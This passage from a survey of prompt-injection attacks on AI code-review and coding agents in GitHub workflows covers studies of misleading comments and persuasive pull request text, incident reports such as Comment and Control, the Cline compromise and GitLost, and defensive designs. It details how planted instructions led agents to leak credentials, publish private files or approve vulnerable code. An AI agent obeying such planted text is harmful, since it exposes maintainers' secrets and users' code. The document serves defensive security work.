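| Remove Markdown files before the review | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Review only trusted authors' pull requests | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
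| Combine the token, tool and Markdown changes | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Add the trusted-author rule to that combination | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

Keeping the token out of the downloaded files had no downside in these tests, so Isbarov and colleagues recommend it to every project. This doesn't protect credentials kept elsewhere, such as the Gemini key. Reviewing only trusted authors' pull requests stopped every attack, but its score of four reviews out of five understates the drawback. A public project may have installed the reviewer precisely to handle the strangers' contributions that this rule excludes.

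Restricting the agent's tools stopped all the thefts because even an agent that obeyed the planted instruction needed a shell to reach the credentials. But all four attacks on the verdict still worked, because the attacker only needed the agent to read the change and post a comment, which a reviewer must be able to do.

Preventing the agent from merging had no effect on the nine attacks as the researchers defined them. The agent could still leak a credential or publish a misleading review. The restriction limits the damage because a person then has to perform the merge, but that person may rely on the agent's review.

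The tool restrictions also failed to stop the attack that runs up the owner's bill. The attacker fills a pull request description to GitHub's maximum length and gets the model to write a very long answer. One successful run cost $1.11, and a run in which the model refused still cost $0.32 because the model had to process the text. Limiting input length before the model runs would reduce this cost but could also reject large, legitimate contributions.

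GitHub can require a maintainer to approve a stranger's workflow before it starts. This prevents all these attacks unless the maintainer approves the run, in which case the agent reads the same text with the same powers.

### A permitted approval based on a false finding

In the four-tool example, the maintainers forbade the reviewer to merge. Suppose the stranger's pull request contains a serious vulnerability and text that persuades the model the code is safe. The reviewer calls `read_diff` and then `post_comment` to report that it found no problems. Neither tool is forbidden, so a check on its tool calls would find nothing wrong. The same would be true if the maintainers allowed the reviewer to approve changes and it approved this one.

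A fixed pipeline is just as exposed, because the sequence of tool names *N*(*q*, *u*) is the same whether the review comment reports the vulnerability or misses it. The harm comes later, when a maintainer or a script merges the change because of the review. Researchers have tested whether false claims about the code, placed in code comments and persuasive pull request descriptions, can make a reviewer miss a vulnerability.

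### Misleading code comments

ALIBI, an automated attack published in 2026, adds false comments to vulnerable code to deceive AI vulnerability detectors. Its developers tested it mainly on code that could try to use a null pointer, a reference to a memory location that doesn't exist. Using one usually crashes the program. They based 125 test cases on real flaws that programmers had since fixed. A coding agent wrote a new version of each function with a flaw of this kind, and the developers kept only versions that compiled and passed any available tests.

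The attacking model, Qwen3.6-27B, then added a comment claiming that another part of the program made the code safe. If the detector still reported the flaw, the attacker read its explanation and revised the comment, up to five times. It could also try ten styles of comment, including a fake security analysis and an invented report from a code-checking tool. The comments did not change how the program behaved.

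| Detector | Flaws found before the attack (of 125) | Of those, still found after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVul | 115 | 3 |
| VulnLLM-R | 113 | 10 |
| Vul-RAG | 111 | 5 |
| VulTrial | 105 | 0 |

OpenVul and VulnLLM-R use models trained to find vulnerabilities. Vul-RAG looks up similar past cases, and VulTrial has several AI agents debate the code. Despite these differences, their detection rates fell from 84–92% to 0–8%. Attacks involving another common memory error, in which a program uses memory it has already released, worked 73–100% of the time.

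Adaptation accounted for most of this effect. A fixed comment stating that the pointer was never null changed only 3–17% of correct verdicts. The successful comments addressed the detector's specific reason for flagging the code, often by describing other code that the detector couldn't access. The results may not apply to a reviewer that can open other files in the repository, because it could check some of these claims. The attacker also had up to 60 attempts per flaw and needed only one to succeed.

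ALIBI tested several remedies. Instructions to distrust comments did little on three of the detectors, where adapted attacks still succeeded at least 91% of the time. On Vul-RAG, the instructions cut the success rate from 96% to between 42% and 49%. Some models' outputs labeled a comment as untrusted and later repeated its claim as fact.

Having the model analyse the code before it saw the comment worked better on some detectors. It stopped every attack on VulnLLM-R and about half of those on OpenVul and Vul-RAG. On VulTrial, attacks still succeeded 96% of the time because agents later in the debate could overturn the first analysis.

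Screening out suspicious comments before the detector read the code was the most effective remedy. Fewer than 3% of the tested comments got through. But the attacker had written those comments to fool the detectors, not the screen, so an attacker who could adapt to the screen might do better.

### Persuasive pull request descriptions

In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied the framing effect, in which the way information is presented changes judgments about its content. They first gave six models source files with prompts that suggested, weakly or strongly, that the code was bug-free or contained a bug. The models generally missed more vulnerabilities when the prompt suggested that the code was bug-free.

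The neutral results weren't a very good baseline, though, because even without any suggestion, five of the six models reported a vulnerability in at least 88% of the files that programmers had already corrected. When the researchers checked 240 of these alerts by hand, 75% were false alarms and the rest pointed to other real bugs. A model that flags nearly everything will catch most vulnerabilities even if it can't tell safe code from unsafe code.

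Their main experiment was closer to normal code review. They took 33 known vulnerabilities from 20 real projects and prepared pull requests that undid the fixes. Claude Code reviewed 17 of the pull requests, using each project's own review instructions, and the commercial reviewer CodeRabbit reviewed the other 16. They worked on private or local copies, and two researchers classified every review as accepting, unclear or rejecting.

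In one version of the attack, the researchers added stock claims, such as that a security expert had written the change. They tried eight combinations of claims on each vulnerability, 264 tests in all. Only one rejection became an acceptance, and repeating the review did not reproduce it. Sometimes the claims worked against the attack. In one case, Claude Code accepted a change with a plain description but rejected it when the description falsely called it a security improvement.

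In the stronger version, a language model wrote detailed arguments based on the code in favor of the change. Each time the reviewer rejected the pull request, the attacking model read the review and revised the description to answer the objections, up to ten times.

| Version of the pull request | Accepted by Claude Code (of 17) | Accepted by CodeRabbit (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 1 | 3 |
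| First set of persuasive arguments | 8 | 7 |
| After revisions | 17 | 15 |
| After revisions, with the description removed | 5 | 11 |
| After revisions, with the description, commit message and code comments removed | 1 | 3 |

When the vulnerable changes had plain descriptions, Claude Code rejected 94% of them and CodeRabbit rejected 81%. After the attack, those rates fell to 0% and 6%. CodeRabbit had accepted three of the plainly described changes because of a separate bug in its software, and it rejected all three when the researchers simulated a fix.

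Some of the arguments were absurd. One project's description included a supposed mathematical proof that nobody could bypass the access rules, and the reviewer gave the change a perfect security score. In another project's description, the argument was that a faulty protection was worse than none because it created false confidence.

CodeRabbit's use of tools gave the attacker another opening. In one case, it searched the code for a function that makes user input safe to display. The attacker had put the function's name in a comment, so the search found a match and CodeRabbit withdrew its objection, although the program never called the function at that point. The tool call was appropriate and its result was accurate, but CodeRabbit drew the wrong conclusion from a text match.

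The researchers also tested whether repeated attempts alone could explain the attack's success. For each of the 17 cases that needed revisions, they generated ten fresh descriptions without showing the attacking model any reviews. At least one fresh description was accepted in seven cases, whereas revision had succeeded in all 17, and no fresh description was accepted in all five repeat reviews. The pull requests that the main attack got accepted, including those that needed no revision, were accepted again in 76% of repeat reviews by Claude Code and 66% by CodeRabbit. Reading the reviewer's objections therefore helped considerably, and an attacker can do this privately on a copy of the project for less than $2 a round.

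Removing all the persuasive text returned acceptances to the level of the plain pull requests. For CodeRabbit, removing only the description wasn't enough, because the commit message or code comments could carry the same argument. The researchers tested this remedy only on successful attacks, so its effect on honest contributions is unknown. Removing the text could also hide useful information, since a description may explain why a strange-looking change is necessary, and a reviewer has to see a comment to report that it is wrong. Showing the reviewer the code first and the text afterwards would keep that information, but VulTrial's results suggest that the text could still overturn a correct first finding.

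### Tests on other reviewers

In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) also reversed old security fixes, but they kept the code the same and compared 15 kinds of persuasive description. These included a false bug report, an appeal to urgency and a claim that colleagues had already approved the change. They started with 2,250 pull requests and kept the 1,062 that had fooled at least one of two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano. They then tested eight reviewing agents on this harder set, using prompts that didn't mention security.

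Claims of earlier approval and invented expert opinions were among the descriptions that most often fooled the small models. Stock claims failed, however, in the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues, where the reviewers were full products and some of the projects supplied security guidance. A tactic that works on a small model with a general prompt may only raise suspicion in a stronger system.

When an agent rejected a submission, Melo and colleagues recorded whether it had identified the actual vulnerability. If the agent objected only to style, an attacker could easily fix the style and submit the same vulnerability again. Reviewers based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 named the vulnerability in more than 80% of cases involving certain flaws that let attackers insert commands or code. For use-after-free errors, in which a program uses memory it has already released, they did so in only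 30% and 20% of cases, respectively.

*Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* retested ALIBI, bias injection and some of the SEVRA-BENCH descriptions on newer reviewers. It used 159 known vulnerabilities, each with a working test that exploited it. The reviewers could run the code. Each attack had at most five attempts, and it counted as a success only if the reviewer approved the change and the vulnerability still worked.

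| Attack | What the attacker changed | Success against Claude Sonnet 5 | Success against GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code revision | The code itself | 20.8% | 15.7% |
| Bias injection | Title and description | 8.2% | 1.3% |
| SEVRA-BENCH descriptions | Title and description | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| ALIBI | A code comment | 1.3% | 1.3% |

These rates are far lower than those in the original studies of bias injection and ALIBI. Better models probably account for some of the difference, but the tests also differed. The new reviewers were told to inspect every changed part independently, and bias injection could no longer use commit messages or code comments. The new test of ALIBI used an agent that could explore and run the whole project, while the original used a detector with a limited view of the code.

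The persuasive text may have had very little effect here. In the code revision attack, Sonnet 5 approved 6.3% of the vulnerable changes in the first round, when they had neutral descriptions and the attacker hadn't yet revised anything. ALIBI got a smaller share approved over five rounds, so its comments may have made the reviewer less likely to approve the changes.

In the code revision attack, the attacker fixed what the reviewer complained about but left another way to exploit the same weakness. In one case, a program that serves files could be tricked into opening files in neighbouring folders. The attacker added the check the reviewer asked for, and the reviewer tested the change and approved it, but the program still followed links that led outside the permitted folder. Editing the description and replying to the reviewer achieved little alone, but combining them with the partial fix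 raised the success rate against Sonnet 5 from 20.8% to 44.0%.

Detailed feedback helped the attacker. The code revision attack succeeded 11.9% of the time when the reviewer gave only a verdict, and 20.8% when it also gave the location and an explanation. The paper recommends withholding these details once a security problem appears, but that would make it harder for honest contributors to fix their code. In an earlier experiment on rejected code, which the paper cites, agents fixed the problem 21% of the time with an explanation and 8% with only a verdict.

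The paper also tested stronger reviewers on the 33 attacks that had fooled Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 caught 23 of them when told to check whether the change removed the root cause of the vulnerability, and 20 when an automated code scan was required. The newer Claude Fable 5.1 caught 18 when it replaced Sonnet 5. Some of these catches may be luck, because the ordinary reviewer might also have caught some of the attacks on a second attempt, which the experiment didn't test.

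A reviewer that was given the working exploit and told to run it caught 29. Real reviewers rarely have an exploit for a vulnerability they haven't found yet. All the reviewers approved the genuine fixes for the same 33 vulnerabilities, so the extra checks caused no false rejections there. The root-cause reviews cost about $52, compared with $12 for the ordinary ones.

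## Reported flaws and attacks in deployed coding agents

Researchers have also found flaws in coding agents that many projects were already using. Most of the public evidence comes from case reports by the people who found a flaw, the vendor, or journalists. In some cases, researchers demonstrated a flaw by attacking their own repositories and reported it to the vendor. In others, real attackers tried to exploit a flaw, and some succeeded while others failed.

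Case reports can describe in detail how an attack worked in a real product, but they can't show how common attacks are. Researchers rarely write about the products they failed to break, and few projects count the planted instructions that their agents ignored. An attacker can delete the issue that contained the instructions, and a company that finds a leaked key may replace it without telling anyone. A rise in reports may mean that attackers have become more active or that more people are looking.

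### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed an attack called Comment and Control. Guan had demonstrated it on three products with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account.

The first product was Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic action that looks for security problems in pull requests. It copied the pull request's title straight into the prompt and ran Claude with no limit on its tools, in a process that held the project's Anthropic API key and GitHub token. Guan opened a pull request whose title contained an instruction to run shell commands. Claude ran them, and the output included both credentials. Claude put that output in its review as a security finding, and the action posted the review as a comment.

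The shell call was forbidden only because the task excluded it; the action had left the shell available. Posting the review was a normal part of the action's job. The credentials also appeared in the workflow's log, which few maintainers read, so an attacker could have collected them there without leaving a suspicious comment.

An outsider could do this only if a project exposed its stored secrets to outsiders' pull requests, for example through the `pull_request_target` trigger. Guan says such projects exist but doesn't estimate how many.

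| Product | Where Guan's team planted the instruction | Where the credentials appeared | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | Review comment and workflow log | Rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, blocked one command, updated the documentation, paid $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | Public issue comment | Added warnings to the system prompt, paid $1,337 |
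| GitHub Copilot agent | Hidden HTML comment in an issue | File in a pull request | Called it a known architectural limitation, paid $500 |

The Copilot attack required a victim to assign the issue to the agent, but the victim would have seen only the issue's harmless visible text. GitHub had given the agent three further defences: a filter that removed credentials from the shell's environment, a scan for secrets before the agent uploaded code, and a network firewall. Guan got past all three. The filter left the credentials in other programs on the same machine. The firewall had to let the agent send code to GitHub, so the stolen data left the same way.

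GitHub first closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it after Guan showed that the software was supposed to prevent the leak. According to GitHub's documentation, text in HTML comments no longer reaches the Copilot agent, though visible text still does.

The other two fixes were narrow. Google added warnings to the prompt but left the Gemini agent's tools unchanged, Guan told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*). Anthropic blocked the command Guan had used to find the credentials. Guan argues that other commands can get the same information and that a reviewer should have a short list of permitted tools, but didn't attempt a full attack on the corrected version.

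Anthropic replied that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That limit is reasonable for a tool that only checks colleagues' work, but projects have the most reason to want a security review when a stranger wrote the code.

### A file-reading tool outside the shell's protection

Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Code Action protected its shell better. When a project let people without write access start the agent, the action ran shell commands in a sandbox and removed credentials from the commands' environment. Microsoft's researchers found that the tool for reading files had no such protection. It ran inside the agent's main process, which still held the credentials, and could open a system file that listed them.

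The researchers demonstrated this in their own test workflow by planting an instruction of the kind that could arrive in an issue or a comment. In response, Claude used the file-reading tool to obtain the project's Anthropic API key and output the key despite its safety training. GitHub's scanner for leaked credentials didn't detect it. Depending on the workflow's settings, an attacker could have collected the key from a public comment, a web request or the log. Microsoft doesn't report anyone stealing a key this way.

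Microsoft reported the flaw to Anthropic on 29 April 2026, and on 5 May Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that refuses to open the sensitive system files. Before then, a maintainer who knew about the protected shell could reasonably have thought the key was out of reach. The process that read files contained the key, so letting a reviewer read files was riskier than it sounds. Keeping the key out of that process would have protected it from every tool.

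Microsoft's team first had an AI model probe the system from outside for an hour, but this turned up nothing useful. They found the flaw only after giving the model the action's source code and directing its analysis.

The team had started looking because they had seen real injection attempts in public repositories. One targeted a copy of a major open-source documentation project, where an agent that handled new issues could search and read files and open pull requests. Someone without permission to write to the repository posted an issue that looked like a request for a diagnostic feature. The agent followed the issue's instructions, found a documentation page and added hidden code that could steal visitors' login sessions. The code could only do harm if someone merged the change and published the page. Microsoft thinks the attacker was using the copy to test the attack before trying it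 elsewhere.

### Attacks that use a developer's own permissions

An agent in a workflow acts with the project's credentials, but an assistant that a developer consults while reviewing code may act with all of that developer's permissions, which can be much broader than the project's.

Dataconomy (2025) describes a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat. An attacker could hide instructions in a part of a pull request that GitHub didn't display, then wait for a developer to ask Copilot about the pull request. Copilot read the hidden text along with the rest. Since Copilot worked with the developer's permissions, the attacker could direct it to search the developer's private repositories for source code or API keys. The attack then sent out what Copilot found through GitHub's image service, which fetches outside pictures for display.

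The developer did nothing unusual and had permission to make each search. How much code the attacker could reach depended on who asked the question. A contractor with access to one repository would have exposed only that repository, while a senior engineer might have exposed most of a company's code.

Attackers can plant instructions in source code itself, without a hidden comment on a pull request. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a proof of concept in which instructions spread through a library's code target Claude Code and Codex while they check the library for security problems. The attack works in modes that let the agents proceed with less human approval, and it requires no instruction file or outside tool.

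### The Cline package compromise

On 17 February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program on npm, a public registry of software packages. Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) reports that this version was available for about eight hours. During that time, anyone who installed the program from npm also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent they hadn't asked for.

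This real attack succeeded, but the harm was limited because the Cline program itself was unchanged and OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project. The same installation script could have delivered malicious software.

A planted instruction was probably the first step. The later steps relied on ordinary weaknesses in how Cline built and published its software.

| Step | What probably happened | What could have stopped it |
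|---|---|---|
| Injection | An issue title led a triage agent to run the attacker's code in its shell | Giving the agent no shell |
| Move to another workflow | That code planted files in a cache that the release workflow also used | Using no shared cache for releases |
| Theft | The release workflow loaded the files, and the attacker obtained its publishing credentials | Replacing long-lived tokens with credentials issued for each release |
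| Publication | Cline cancelled the wrong npm token, and somebody used the one that still worked | Testing that the stolen token had stopped working |

Cline had added the triage agent in December 2025 to sort new issues. Any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue, and the workflow copied the issue's title into Claude's prompt. The agent's GitHub token could only read the repository and write to issues. But workflows on a project's main branch share a cache, which stores files to speed up later runs. A nightly workflow that published test releases loaded software from that cache, and its credentials also allowed it to publish ordinary releases.

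In *Clinejection*, the researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) describes finding the flaw in late December and testing the injection on a copy of the repository, where Claude ran the planted command every time. Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January and tried several more times to reach the company. After getting no useful response, Khan published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

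By then someone else had tried the attack. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An unknown user had opened it on Cline's repository on 28 January. Its title contained an instruction that closely matched one in Khan's public test copy. Khan had also noticed odd failures in Cline's nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February, consistent with a tampered cache.

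Bargury concludes with high confidence that this user stole the credentials and later published the package. The order of events supports that, but part of the chain is inferred, because the published evidence shows a planted instruction followed by signs of tampering, with no record of Claude running the command on Cline's own repository. Khan called the triage agent the most obvious way in but wasn't sure that the attacker had used it. The Hacker News (2026) also reported that the attacker's identity and aims were unclear. The attacker certainly misused the npm token, and the injection is a well-supported explanation of how they got it.

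Cline had a chance to prevent the last step. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to hold working credentials, and Khan passed this on to Cline. Cline replied that it had replaced them all, but it had deleted the wrong npm token, and the management page it checked showed no active tokens. Cline has since dropped AI triage, stopped using the cache in workflows that hold publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with credentials tied to a particular workflow run.

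Rizwan compares giving a shell to an agent that reads strangers' issues to giving one to every GitHub user.

### The hackerbot-claw campaign

By contrast, the instructions planted by the GitHub account hackerbot-claw failed. The account attacked public repositories between 21 February and 2 March 2026, and its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Sharma's (2026) *hackerbot-claw*, a report from the workflow security company StepSecurity, lists seven targets but gives different counts, from four to six, of how many were compromised. Some of the evidence is indirect, such as a step that took more than two minutes when it should have taken milliseconds.

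In most of these attacks, the attacker altered scripts that a workflow would run, or put commands in file names and branch names that a workflow would paste into a shell. These methods didn't involve deceiving a language model. The worst damage was to Trivy, a widely used security scanner. The attacker stole a token, which somebody then used to make the repository private, delete years of releases and publish a suspicious extension for code editors.

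Two of the targeted projects had workflows that used Claude. In the first, ambient-code/platform, an automatic reviewer downloaded the proposed branch and read its CLAUDE.md file as project guidance. The attacker opened a pull request that replaced the file with instructions to edit the README, commit the edit and post a comment approving the change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused, warned the maintainers and recommended that they close the pull request. In a second pull request, the attacker disguised the instructions as the project's review guidelines, and Claude refused again.

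The maintainers had also limited Claude to four GitHub commands, for viewing a pull request, viewing its diff, listing issues and posting comments. Even if Claude had obeyed the attacker, it couldn't have committed the edit with these commands. It could have posted the false approval as a comment, though, so the project depended on Claude's refusal to prevent that part of the attack.

By contrast, in tests by Isbarov and colleagues, two older Claude models followed malicious instruction files every time. Sonnet 4.6 may be better at spotting them. The instructions also differed, and an order to commit an unexplained edit is more suspicious than a rule that another team handles one kind of security check. Two pull requests are too few to show which difference mattered more.

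The second project belonged to the software company Datadog. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Datadog engineers Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes two issues aimed at a Claude agent that assigns new issues to teams. One contained an instruction to label every open issue, and the other to change the file that determines who reviews which code. Both referred to safeguards in the agent's system prompt, so the attacker evidently knew something about them. Claude identified both as attempts at manipulation and didn't follow them. The engineers add that a successful attack on this agent couldn't have reached sensitive secrets or changed the code.

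Hours earlier, the same attacker had succeeded against another Datadog repository without using a language model. A workflow there pasted file names into a shell, and the attacker's second attempt ran a command hidden in a file name. The attacker used it to push a harmless commit to a new branch. Company-wide rules prevented any change to the main branch, and Datadog merged a fix about eleven hours after the first malicious pull request.

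Four refusals are encouraging but too few to estimate how often Claude would refuse. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of at least one success against Claude Opus 4.6. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 0.24% chance of success, and the model would resist four in a row 99% of the time. But a model that obeyed one attack in five would still resist four in a row 41% of the time.

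Datadog's engineers recovered the account's activity log for the last days of the campaign, which contained 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments across nine repositories. Failed attempts normally leave no such public count. The account also drew attention to itself by putting its name in the planted text and emoji in its branch names. An attacker who avoided such identifying marks could have made the same attempts without anyone connecting them.

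GMO Flatt Security notes that, by default, Anthropic's action lets only people with write access start the agent. Cline and ambient-code had both turned that check off for all users, as had Microsoft's researchers for their test.

### How GitHub Agentic Workflows separates reading from writing

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs coding agents from a written task file but does not let them make changes themselves. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't. By default, a run has several stages.

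1. The agent works in an isolated container with read-only access to GitHub. Separate programs hold the credentials for the model and other services and pass the agent's requests along. A firewall limits which sites the agent can contact.
2. When the agent asks to post a comment or open a pull request, the request goes into a buffer and nothing changes on GitHub.
3. After the agent stops, ordinary code checks the buffered requests. It rejects kinds of action that the maintainers haven't allowed, enforces limits such as three pull requests per run, and removes secrets and unwanted links.
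4. A separate job, which has only the permissions it needs, carries out what remains.

Before the last stage, a further automatic check looks for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*.

The maintainers in the four-tool example could build their reviewer this way and allow only one output, a comment. The agent would still run as a ReAct loop while reading, so it could follow the date function into other files. If the stranger's text led it to request a merge, the request would not match the permitted output. The agent would also have no token to merge another way, so the ban would no longer depend on the model obeying it.

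A team can build a small version by hand. In a sample workflow from Hamsen and colleagues, Claude sorts pull requests into three categories. Claude is allowed to read one file, which contains the pull request's title, and to write its answer to another. Ordinary code rejects any answer that isn't one of the three categories. The workflow supplies the GitHub token explicitly only to the final step, which applies the label.

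GitHub also offers a filter on what the agent reads. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes ranking content by its author's standing in the project and by whether a maintainer has endorsed it. Maintainers set a minimum rank, and ordinary software withholds everything below it. GitHub Next suggests that code review agents should see only merged code. That would keep out a stranger's instructions but also the stranger's pull request, so it suits agents that look for problems in existing code, not agents that review new contributions.

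### GitLost

In July 2026 the security company Noma disclosed GitLost, a way to make an agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows publish private files. Noma demonstrated it on its own repositories. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), the researchers opened an issue in a public repository and wrote it as a routine request from a sales executive, with instructions for the agent inside.

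Noma had set up the workflow so that the agent could read the organisation's other repositories and comment in public. The workflow started when someone assigned the issue. The agent then read the README file of a private repository in the same organisation and posted the contents as a public comment. The model had refused the original instruction but followed it after a small change in wording.

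Separating reading from writing doesn't address this, because the agent never needed write access to the private repository and the maintainers had allowed it to comment. A filter that removes secrets such as passwords and access tokens would be unlikely to block a README. Either tool call might occur in a run without an attack, and the harm came from passing the result of one to the other.

The Next Web's *GitLost* reports Noma's view that no code fix is possible. That may be right about making a model ignore every planted instruction, but ordinary software can still prevent the leak. The filtering system that GitHub Next describes attaches a label to data showing which private repositories it came from. Let *S* be the set of such labels. An agent may then write to a destination only if

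*S*(agent) ⊆ *S*(destination),

so that everything the agent has read is something the destination may contain. After the agent reads the private README, *S*(agent) contains that repository. For a public issue, *S*(destination) is empty, so the software would refuse the comment whatever the model wanted. GitHub Next wrote that its system tracked these labels but didn't yet enforce the rule, and therefore couldn't prevent leaks between repositories.

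Until software enforces such a rule, maintainers can limit the agent to the repository it works on. That would have stopped Noma's demonstration, but it would also prevent the agent from doing any task that needs code from elsewhere in the organisation.

Noma told GitHub about the flaw before publishing and proposed a warning in the documentation. In early July, The Next Web reported that GitHub hadn't added one. Callahan later reported in *GitLost* that GitHub did update its documentation but issued no security advisory. GitHub evidently treated the problem as an unsafe configuration that each project was responsible for avoiding.

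### Keeping three capabilities apart

GitLost closely resembles an attack that Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner demonstrated more than a year earlier, in May 2025. They used an issue in a public repository to make an agent connected to GitHub reveal information from its user's private repositories. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* discusses that attack and uses the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out.

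Microsoft gives maintainers a similar rule, which it calls the Agents Rule of Two. A workflow should never combine all three of these capabilities:

- processing untrusted input, such as issues and pull requests
- access to sensitive systems or secrets
- changing something or communicating with the outside.

Microsoft's third item is broader than Willison's, which matters in the four-tool example because a forbidden merge needn't send out any private data. A rule that covers only leaks could miss such a merge. Under Microsoft's rule, the reviewer has all three capabilities because it reads a stranger's diff, holds a token that can change the main branch, and can merge.

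An agent that reviews public contributions has to read untrusted input and post comments, so the capability to remove is usually its access to sensitive data. In Comment and Control, this would have meant keeping the credentials out of the process that ran Claude's commands. In GitLost, it would have meant denying the agent access to private repositories.

Cline's case shows how easy it is to misjudge what a workflow can reach. The triage agent's own token was weak, and a maintainer who read only that workflow's file might have concluded that an API key was the only thing worth stealing. But the shared cache connected the workflow to the publishing credentials. To apply the rule properly, maintainers have to consider every other workflow that later uses something the agent can change.

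The rule doesn't protect the reviewer's verdict, which planted text could still corrupt after Isbarov and colleagues restricted their agents' tools.
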